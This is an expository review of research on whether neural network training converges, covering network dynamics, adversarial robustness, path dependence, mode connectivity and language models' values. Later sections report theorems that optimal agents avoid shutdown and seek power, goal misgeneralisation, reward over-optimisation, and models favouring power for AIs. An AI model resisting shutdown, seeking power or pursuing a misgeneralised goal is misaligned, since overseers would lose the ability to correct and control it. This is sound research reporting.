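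The dynamics were still far from identical. Huang and colleagues split the recorded activity of a single network into two halves as a null baseline, and the distance between the halves was on average about a tenth of the distance between different networks. The convergence also didn't extend to every internal property. When they compared representations without regard to how activity changes over time, the differences between networks did not follow the same trends.

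### Why weights and dynamics can move in opposite directions

A harder task can make the weights less alike simply because the networks have to move further from where they started. Networks can sometimes do an easy task by using the random features they begin with and adjusting little else. On harder tasks, they have to reshape those features, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues found that networks with harder tasks moved further from their initial weights. Networks with different seeds start from different weights, so moving further can leave them further apart even if they end up computing in similar ways.

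To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the strength of feature learning. They scaled down the network's output and raised the learning rate to match, so the network had to change its weights more to produce the same answer. The dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. But behaviour on longer trials varied more between networks, so similar dynamics during training don't guarantee similar off-distribution behaviour. The average loss on those longer trials also rose. The researchers suggest that the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

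The effect of network size depends on what else changes with it. Wider networks usually do less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate to keep the strength of feature learning roughly constant across widths. Without this control, the widest networks in the memory task relied more on their random starting features, and their dynamics became less alike.

The finding that larger networks have more similar weights is less secure. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the matched distance by the number of weights. If the typical difference between two matched weights stayed the same, doubling the width would double the distance but quadruple the number of weights, so the score would halve anyway. At least some of the apparent convergence could come from this formula. (Similarity scores between representations can also rise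 with model size by chance, though for a different reason.)

The trends extend somewhat beyond the four tasks. Dynamics and weights followed the same trends when networks learned to predict the next step of a chaotic system. Making the wave task harder had the same effect in a smaller test with gated networks.

But Huang and colleagues compared networks only with others trained on the same task under the same conditions, so they measured agreement between seeds. A harder task and a stronger penalty both increased that agreement, although they should have opposite effects on the distance between networks trained on different objectives. Researchers could test this by training some networks to report which of two pulses was larger and others to report whether their sum exceeded a threshold. If the objective sets the endpoint, a longer delay should maintain or widen the gap between the two groups,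 while a stronger penalty should narrow it.

### Similarity under adversarial training

An image classifier can make a mistake when someone changes a photograph so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by using altered photographs during training. For each photograph x with label y, the computer searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, within a size limit ε, and the network then trains on the result. It therefore minimises

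average over photographs of the highest loss(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. As ε grows, the network has to give the right label to every image in a larger region around each photograph.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found, in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, that image classifiers with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust to such attacks. They first had to deal with a weakness of similarity scores such as CKA. *a better index of similarity*, Jones's account of the work, gives an example. If one network detects cats' ears and another detects their tails, both respond to the same photographs, because most cats have both. Their CKA score will be high even though they rely on different features.

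Jones and colleagues separated such features by making new images for each network. They adjusted a photograph of something else, such as a toucan, until the network's activations matched those for a photograph of a cat. For the network that detects tails, this would produce a toucan with a cat's tail. The image would have no cat's ears, so the other network would respond differently. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs. It was much lower on these inverted images, but rose as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues proposed that sufficiently constrained networks learn similar features whatever their architecture, which they call the modified universality hypothesis.

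Three years later, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with four similarity measures and three sets of photographs. On inverted images, representations became more alike as robustness increased, for all three sets. On ordinary photographs, this happened consistently only for the full ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure rose significantly.

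The networks' predictions for ordinary photographs became less alike as robustness increased. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which gives them more room to disagree, but lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Klabunde and colleagues took the most robust ImageNet networks, replaced the final layer of each, and trained only the new layer. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, yet they mostly agreed with each other more than either the originals or ordinary networks did.

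So the representations shared enough information to support similar predictions, but the original final layers used it differently. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that these layers hadn't finished converging, since earlier work found that layers near the input settle first. But the new layers learned from the standard photographs and lost some of the networks' robustness, so their objective also differed. Training the original final layers for longer on altered photographs would help separate the two explanations.

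In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) also varied the task. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and measured to what extent image changes that didn't affect one network's representation also didn't affect the other's. Adversarial training substantially increased this agreement in every layer, even though the networks had learned different labels from different photographs.

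Adversarial training adds the same demand to both objectives, so a larger ε makes the objectives themselves more alike. This could explain why the networks appear to converge under pressure. Nanda and colleagues also found that agreement between networks of similar design dropped when only one of them had adversarial training, which suggests that the shared demand matters. A stricter test would use different demands, for example by training one network to ignore small changes to pixels and another to ignore rotations. If robustness in general leads to one endpoint, the two networks should still become more alike as both demands grow stronger.

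### Consistent and random errors in language models

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. Some of its errors recur on every attempt and others come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between them changes with longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models. They split the error into two parts:

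error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. The main score, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its average answer is correct and all its errors are random.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. With the squared-error version of the score, three models would compare as follows.

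| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest incoherence, although its answers vary less than the second model's. So incoherence can rise because a model has started to solve questions it always used to get wrong, even if its answers don't vary more.

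Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so they also split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent, even though both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern in programming tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions.

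Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but a larger share was random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias (consistent error) fell faster with size than variance (random error) did, so variance became the main limit on performance.

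Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler setting, where they trained Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger Transformers ended closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. They take this to mean that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

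They conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This bears only indirectly on where training ends, because the randomness comes from repeatedly sampling one finished model. In the crossed design, that would count as measurement error, not as a difference between seeds. If one model always answered B and a copy trained with another seed always answered C, both would have an incoherence of 0 despite never agreeing. To measure convergence, researchers would have to train several copies, sample each one many times, and separate the consistent errors that all copies make from those that only some make.

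A model's errors can also become more scattered even as they become more like those of other models. Hägele and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues as evidence that different models' errors align more closely as the models grow more capable. Two models could increasingly favour the same wrong answer on average, even if each gives it only some of the time.

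### Optimising a flawed reward

Random errors tend to cancel when we average many attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged one model's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Consistent errors therefore matter more when the training objective is wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. More capable models may close the first gap, but they can't close the second by following the objective more closely.

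In the one-weight example with λ = 1, suppose the reward sets a target of 5 when the developers wanted 4. As c grows, the endpoint reaches 4 at c = 4 and then continues towards 5. More pressure therefore improves the result by the developers' standard at first, then makes it worse. Researchers call this over-optimising a reward. Every seed would produce the same error, and the flaw in the reward would determine its size and direction.

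Hägele and colleagues expect the second gap to dominate as capabilities increase, but they have not measured this. They chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that flawed rewards played no meaningful part in them. An experiment could train two groups of models on the same task, giving each group a reward with a different flaw, and increase the amount of training for both. If the reward determines the endpoint, errors should become more consistent within each group, and the two groups should settle on different mistakes.

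## Does a network return to the endpoint after being pushed off it?

Training runs may end in the same place because it is an attractor, a state that training returns to after small disturbances. Or the runs may have started close together and followed the same route. The most direct test for an attractor is to change a trained network slightly, resume training and see whether it returns to the endpoint.

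After a push, a network can return to its endpoint, stay displaced or move to another stable state. In the earlier two-weight model, the effect of a push that unbalances the weights without changing the output decays under SGD with noisy labels but persists under full-batch descent. Under Milnor's rule, a value at 0 returns there after a small push but continues to 1 after a push beyond 0.5. Researchers therefore need to try pushes of several sizes to distinguish a persistent displacement from a jump to another stable state. A persistent displacement typically grows with the size of the push, whereas a jump happens only above some threshold and ends in the same place each time.

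### How to run the test

1. Train a network up to a chosen step and save it, including the state of the optimiser.
2. Make two copies and disturb one of them, for example by adding noise to its weights, replacing some units or training it on other data for a while.
3. Train both copies on the same batches in the same order.
4. Measure the difference in a stated property straight after the disturbance and at intervals from then on.

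The undisturbed copy is necessary because a network may still be changing when the test begins. Researchers should also train a pair of copies that differ only trivially, such as in batch order, to measure how far apart ordinary runs drift. Even if the network returns exactly to the endpoint, the result applies only to the objective used in the test, as the one-weight example showed.

### Early and late pushes

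Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran this test on small residual networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. To decide whether two copies had ended in the same region, they measured the loss barrier between them. If A and B are the copies' weights, then

barrier = highest value, for α between 0 and 1, of loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − α × loss(A) − (1 − α) × loss(B)

The barrier between two copies of a network is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights and has to output 1 for an input of 1. The weight pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.25, so their product is 1.56 and the squared error is 0.32. That is the highest loss on the line, so the barrier is 0.32.

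Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the copies, even though they then trained on identical batches. The same pushes had much less effect when made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only pushes about a tenth the size of the initial weights left any barrier. Reordering units to match them across the copies didn't lower the barriers, so the copies probably differed in more than unit order.

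A late push therefore usually leaves a network in the same low-loss region, but the network doesn't necessarily return to the same endpoint. Kwok and colleagues note that even copies with no barrier between them had somewhat different representations. The learning rate also fell steadily after a short warm-up, so copies pushed late had fewer and smaller steps in which to separate. Raising the learning rate again after a late push would show how much of the stability comes from the network itself.

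Larger batches, a longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network all made runs more stable, although combining the last two didn't remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Weight decay made runs less stable, which is surprising because it draws endpoints together in the one-weight example.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, describe a disturbance that mostly faded. They trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks and, in six runs, replaced the 25 least active of the 128 units in each hidden layer with new random ones every 400 updates. To measure the effect, they trained a copy of each network on a new task for 100 updates and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Their score is about zero if disturbed runs differ from undisturbed ones no more than undisturbed runs differ from each other. It was 10.4 directly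 after a replacement, −0.06 after 100 updates and −0.05 after 200. At 300 updates it was 0.39, a small rise they can't explain. The networks' ability to learn new tasks recovered quickly, but the experiment replaced only the least active units and didn't check whether the representations recovered too.

### The path-dependence debate

AI alignment researchers began debating path dependence in 2022 because it affects what developers can do about an unsafe model. They were mainly concerned with off-distribution behaviour, such as whether a model stays honest on questions whose answers nobody can check.

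If path dependence is high, features that form early tend to last, so a safety test or correction made halfway through training would probably still hold at the end. But two companies that follow slightly different versions of a recipe could get models that behave very differently. If path dependence is low, their models should behave alike, and researchers could predict the result from the kinds of solution that training favours, without following each step. However, a late reorganisation of the network could invalidate an early safety test.

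Path dependence covers several properties that researchers can test separately.

| Question | Test | Consequence if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do runs vary? | Change only the seed | Developers have to test each model, not just the recipe |
| Do they form distinct groups? | Plot one property for many runs | The average may describe none of the models |
| Are the groups stable? | Push a network towards another group and resume training | Small corrections fade, but a large enough one lasts |
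| Can we predict a run's group early? | Compare measurements from mid-training with the final model | Developers can stop a bad run early |

The researchers who drew these distinctions suspected that the properties tend to occur together, but they had no proof, and one can occur without the others. For example, two groups of networks might look stable for most of training, then stop differing when both develop the same new mechanism. The question-forming models of Zhao and colleagues varied between seeds and formed groups, but comparing seeds can't show whether a model would stay in its group after a push.

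Some participants thought the ease of replicating training results was already strong evidence against path dependence. One critic replied that even if nearly all random starts led to the same endpoint, a simple deliberate nudge could still lead elsewhere. If only one start in 10¹⁵ led to a different endpoint, no feasible number of seeds would reveal it. But picking out one possibility in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, which even a crude intervention can supply.

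The critic's example was a two-layer network, 500 units wide, that separates two classes of points. When trained with a penalty on the size of the weights, the network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did without one. When the penalty applied for only the first 100 steps, the network learned a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

The other side agreed that such a nudge would probably work, but didn't want to call this path dependence because the path would almost never matter in ordinary training. So the disagreement is partly about what the term means. Developers need to measure random variation to know whether a safety test's result will hold for the next run, and they need to know what deliberate nudges can do if they want to steer a model.

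*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* applies the debate to fine-tuning, in which a language model is trained further on a particular task. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task often end up with barriers between them and generalise differently. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, don't have these barriers. The post suggests that models trained closer to convergence are less path dependent during fine-tuning.

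The two models also differ in other ways. Kwok and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning one kind of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version pretrained longest had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model, on mathematics problems. So longer pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning less path dependent.

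### Learning two tasks in opposite orders

Mutlu trained pairs of digit networks that differed only in the order of their first two tasks, so they can be used to test whether a difference in early training fades. Both networks in each pair then received identical further training, which he calls common relaxation. In the 16 pairs that matched in accuracy, the representations still fell short of perfect CKA agreement by 0.139.

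In a separate experiment with five pairs, he extended the common training to 50,000 updates, or 128 passes through the data. The gap was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 at the end, when the accuracies of the two networks in a pair differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average. The gap grew in four of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rising trend, but the gap showed no sign of shrinking to zero.

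The effect doesn't depend on the networks first learning different digits. In another experiment, both networks learned all ten digits throughout, but one first saw upright images and the other first saw images rotated by 90 degrees. After both networks had trained on both kinds of image, all five pairs matched in accuracy, with a gap of 0.162.

The activation function may contribute to the gap. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image receives no updates, so it can't recover from earlier training unless changes in the layers before it reactivate it. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero. After 50,000 updates, the gap was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. It was smaller with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

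This is a single-author preprint on a small, easy task. More seriously, it doesn't compare the gap of 0.139 with ordinary differences between seeds, so we can't tell whether the gap is a lasting effect of task order or just how far apart any two runs would end. Since changing a single weight separated Kwok and colleagues' runs, even a trivial difference might have produced a similar gap.

A better control would train pairs of networks in the same task order after changing one weight in one network of each pair. If their gap were also about 0.14, changing the task order would have had no more effect than changing one weight. But the representations would still have failed to converge, which is evidence against a single attractor for them under this recipe.

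Training also used no weight decay and probably had little SGD noise, either of which might have closed the gap. SGD noise can erase differences only while the network still makes errors on its training examples, and after so many passes these networks probably made very few. Repeating the experiment with weight decay, or with some wrong labels to keep the noise going, would be a stronger test of whether early differences can last.

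### Low-loss paths between solutions

Differences can last because good solutions can form connected sets. In the two-weight model, a straight line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) crosses a loss barrier of 0.32, but the loss stays at zero along the curve uw = 1. Researchers say two trained networks have mode connectivity when a low-loss path joins them, and linear mode connectivity when that path is straight.

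*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight paths typically fail to connect the raw weights of two networks, but often succeed after researchers correct for symmetries such as the order of the units. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), straight paths can also connect runs that share a partly trained starting point. This agrees with the finding that runs become harder to separate after the start of training.

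In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the units would be enough to join independent SGD solutions by a straight line. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration, in 2023, worked only for networks with one kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended it to other normalisation methods, but the first demonstration for Transformers used a broader class of symmetries than reordering. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that straight connections improve with width and get worse with depth.

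Curved paths are easier to find. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used them to join independently trained models that add numbers modulo 97, and accuracy stayed above 99.85 per cent along the whole path. Ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all the low-loss solutions to this task form one connected region, although ten successful paths can't prove it.

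If training brings networks back to a connected region of solutions from outside, the region as a whole attracts them, and their loss ends at the same value. But where each network stops within the region can still depend on where it started, and so can any property that varies across the region. A connected region can also contain a single point that attracts networks, as the curve uw = 1 does when noisy SGD balances the weights. A low-loss path between two solutions therefore shows that a network could move from one to the other without getting worse, but not that training would move it.

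### Pushing a network through its region

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved trained networks through such regions in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. Their method finds directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the outputs. It takes a small step in one of these directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeats. They can also steer the network towards a chosen property, such as a low CKA with its original version.

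The first test used recurrent networks with 64 units that had to remember three values. Networks trained from different seeds had very similar representations. The steered networks ended up several times further from the originals than networks from different seeds were from each other, but still solved the task with over 99.9 per cent accuracy. Even without steering, one network lost its eight fixed points. Its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, one for each combination of values, while its outputs stayed steady.

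Huang and colleagues then resumed SGD on the original task for 8,000 steps. The steered networks settled into slightly better solutions nearby, but their representations didn't move back towards the originals. Although runs from random starts had agreed closely, networks deliberately pushed elsewhere stayed there, much as the critic in the path-dependence debate had argued. The result is limited because the original training used a different optimiser, Adam, and the loss was already so low that there was little error left for SGD to correct. Longer or noisier training might still bring the networks back.

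The pushed networks also behaved differently in conditions outside their training distribution. One was worse at keeping its memories through long stretches without input, and another was worse at recovering when the researchers disturbed its activity.

The method also worked on an image classifier with 22 million weights. Changing the weights by 1.3 per cent made its representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent. Random changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left similarity to the original (CKA) above 0.98, so the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. This shows that networks with very different representations exist close to the trained one in weight space. To find out whether training would undo the change, researchers would have to resume training on ImageNet.

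### A connectivity test on 18 language models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested connectivity between small additions to a model, rather than between separately trained models. In each of 18 language models, they kept the weights fixed and trained one vector (a list of numbers) per layer, which the model adds to its activations for every input. They trained sets of these vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, using three seeds for each.

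They then took two sets for the same behaviour and tested five points on the straight line between them. Even at the weakest point, the model kept a median of 99 per cent of the gain in the behaviour. For the five behaviours that follow a rule, such as copying, a line of the same length in a random direction kept 0 per cent. In one model, the two sets pointed in very different directions (cosine 0.13), yet the behaviour still held along the line between them. It also held when the example answers came from a different source, in all 11 models and three languages tested.

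The region around each solution was also fairly wide, since vectors rotated by up to 34 degrees kept at least 90 per cent of the gain. Training from different seeds therefore produced different vectors with the same behaviour, which suggests a connected region rather than a single point. But all the vectors for a model acted on the same frozen network, so the result doesn't show that separately trained language models are connected.

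Gröger and colleagues could easily add a return test by rotating a trained set of vectors by 30 degrees, which preserves most of the behaviour, and then resuming training. If the vectors turned back to their original direction, that direction would be an attractor, but if they stopped as soon as the full behaviour returned, the attractor would only be the region of directions that produce it.

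## Do trained agents and language models converge on the same goals, values or habits?

Researchers infer an agent's goal from its choices, especially in situations where two goals would lead to different choices, because they can't read the goal from the agent's weights. In theory, agents with very different objectives might all pursue some of the same goals, such as money, freedom of movement and staying switched on, because these help with almost any aim. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

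### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a finite set of states. The agent's action in each state leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function assigns every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

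Suppose an agent can go left to a room where it will stay forever, or go right and choose between two such rooms. If only the long-run average reward counts, the optimal policy goes to the room with the highest reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms. The optimal policy goes left in two of them and right in four, and the same is true for any three different numbers.

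Turner and colleagues also define "most" this way. For any reward function, they consider every version that assigns the same set of rewards to the states differently. Going right is optimal for at least as many of these versions as going left. The proof pairs the versions up, because whenever left is the better choice in one, swapping the rewards of the left room and a room on the right makes right the better choice. The count weights all versions equally, although designers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random.

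Shutdown is like the single room on the left, because an agent can't leave it. If the agent could instead stay forever in any of 999 other states, shutdown is the best option in only one version in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

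Turner and colleagues define the power of a state roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice between two rooms the agent can never leave has a power of 2/3. Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, going to the more powerful state is a detour under most reward functions.

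The theorems' main conditions are that the agent can fully observe the state of the world and that the options on one side of the choice include a copy of the options on the other. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this symmetry. The shutdown result also requires the agent to maximise its long-run average reward, because an agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prefer the side with more rooms.

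Most importantly, the theorems describe optimal policies, not trained ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect the main conclusions to apply to trained agents too, but leave the question to later work. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops optimality and requires only that changing the target of a decision-making process can redirect its choices. This weaker requirement covers any process whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

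Both arguments assume that the agent responds to its objective. The argument that pairs reward functions fails if the agent goes left whatever the reward. Instrumental convergence is therefore almost the opposite of reaching an endpoint that doesn't depend on the objective. Agents share the tendency because each one follows its own reward, and an optimal agent would shut itself down if the reward for shutdown were high enough.

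To test whether trained agents stay alive whatever their reward, researchers would have to train them on many different rewards, including some that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent finish the game and also satisfy a reward for curiosity. But both rewards favour survival, so agents trained on them would stay alive whether they were following their rewards or had a fixed tendency to survive.

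Suppose researchers trained 100 agents in an environment with a shutdown state and nine other permanent states, shuffling ten different rewards among these states for each agent. About ten agents would choose shutdown if they all acted optimally, but also if they all picked a permanent state at random. The researchers would therefore need to check which agents shut down. If the agents follow their rewards, only those with the highest reward for shutdown will choose it. If training leads agents to survival whatever their rewards, even those agents will stay on.

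### Agents that learn different goals from the same training

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the rewarded goal during training but differs from it elsewhere. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues reported an example with agents that had learned to find an object in a maze. When the agents had to choose between an object that matched the original's colour and one that matched its shape, they seemed to prefer the matching colour.

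Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel, meaning the amount of red, green or blue in each pixel. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. Some seeds also produced agents that behaved unlike the others in unfamiliar situations.

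An invented example shows why the color channel matters. A yellow pixel is strong in red and green, while a red pixel is strong only in red. If the goal during training is a yellow line on a dark background, an agent can earn full reward by looking for either strong green or strong red. If it must then choose between a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that looks for green will go to the gem, as if it valued yellow things. An agent that looks for red will find both objects equally bright and may go to the line because of its shape.

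The maze results show that the goal an agent learns can depend on the random seed, which is evidence against a single endpoint for the goal under this training recipe. They don't show how strongly the reward could control the goal. To test that, researchers would have to separate colour from shape during training and reward some agents only for the right colour and others only for the right shape. If the agents rewarded for shape learned their task but still followed colour when tested, colour would be a candidate attractor.

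### Do larger language models share more preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, which have no single goal object that researchers can recolour, by asking them to choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question gave the model two descriptions, and it had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders so that a habit of answering A would cancel out. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones.

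They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models answered more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues checked for cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent. To measure agreement between models, the researchers treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of lists. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities,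 even when they came from different families. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data caused this, but they didn't test it.

Some of the apparent convergence could come from the greater consistency of larger models. If a model answers partly at random, its fitted utilities contain noise, and noise makes any two lists look less alike. Let ρ be the share of the variation in each list that reflects stable preferences. Then, roughly,

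measured similarity = ρ × similarity of the stable preferences

Suppose the stable preferences of any two models have a similarity of 0.8. Two small models with reliability ρ = 0.5 would have a measured similarity of 0.40, and two large ones with ρ = 0.95 would have 0.76, although the large models' stable preferences are no more alike. To correct for this, researchers could estimate each model's reliability by splitting its answers in half, fitting utilities to each half, and comparing the two sets of utilities.

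The measured similarity also depends on which outcomes are compared. Any model that understands the descriptions can distinguish pleasant outcomes from terrible ones. As models improve, they may agree more about these easy cases without agreeing about difficult ones. Reporting the similarity separately for outcomes people disagree about would show whether this explains the trend.

Other researchers doubt that survey answers reveal stable preferences at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that tests of language models' cultural values are unreliable. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models' preferences rarely formed cycles, which is some evidence that their answers weren't purely random. But a model could be consistent in one question format and answer differently in another.

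Mazeika and colleagues also scored the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this tendency didn't change with scale. Larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power, though some capable models still favoured it. These results are relevant to instrumental convergence, but they cover the models' stated preferences, not what the models would do to achieve a goal.

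In another of the paper's experiments, Mazeika and colleagues did change the objective, training a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Changing the objective can therefore change a language model's preferences. To find out why models' preferences ordinarily grow more alike, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on separate bodies of text, give them all the same later training, and check whether the trend persists.

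### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Companies usually make a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, and further training then makes its answers more useful and acceptable. In the second stage, many developers use a reward model, a network that scores answers after training on pairs in which people or other models have marked the better one. Developers normally build the reward model from an existing language model.

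In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied whether reward models keep the values of the language models they start from. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing.

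These ten models also differed in their later training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but it never closed.

| Training data | Base models | Gap in values at the end |
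|---|---|---|
| About 77,000 pairs | Llama and Gemma | Narrower than at the start, but still present |
| About 106,000 pairs | Llama and Gemma | Largely gone |
| About 100,000 pairs | Qwen compared with Llama or Gemma | Still present |
| More than 630,000 pairs, with a term that preserves the base model's abilities | Llama and Gemma | Large |

The last row comes from reward models that other researchers trained, and the extra term in their objective may explain why the gap persisted after training on so much data. Still, the table is good evidence that networks trained on the same preference data can end up with different values. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between Llama and Gemma in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to the words, before any preference training.

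The gap may have persisted partly because of the training method, a common shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might have closed the gap sooner.

Christian and colleagues compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models and found that the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. This seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more alike. Both can be true, because two models can agree on most of 500 outcomes and still differ in which of two good things they rank first.

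The score for this contrast also exaggerates differences between confident models. If one model gives a word probability p and another gives it q, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If the first model chooses a word with probability p = 0.2 and the second with probability q = 0.6, the score is 0.44. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.06, the score is 0.044, although the second model is still three times as likely to choose the word. If larger models concentrate their probability on fewer words, the score can rise while the ratio stays the same.

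The experiments varied the base model and the amount of data far more than the objective. Christian and colleagues used two collections of preferences, and switching between them made little difference, but both rewarded answers that people generally prefer. They also didn't compare several seeds for each base model. A fuller experiment would train each base model separately on data that favours achievement and on data that favours relationships, with several seeds for each combination. This crossed design would show whether the objective, the starting model or chance has the largest effect.

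### What models answer about changes to themselves

Some researchers argue that ordinary training already draws language models towards good behaviour, so that a friendly character is an attractor. In late 2025, a researcher tested this by asking 22 models from five companies to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence. The researcher also scored each trait for alignment, which here included accepting human control, and correlated these scores with the models' answers.

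All 22 models opposed becoming more dishonest, harmful or power-seeking. But they also opposed becoming more stupid, inarticulate or anxious, so they may just have been rejecting unpleasant words. Across the full set of traits, models from different companies differed greatly. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.73 for Anthropic's models and between 0.51 and 0.67 for Google's. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it was 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero.

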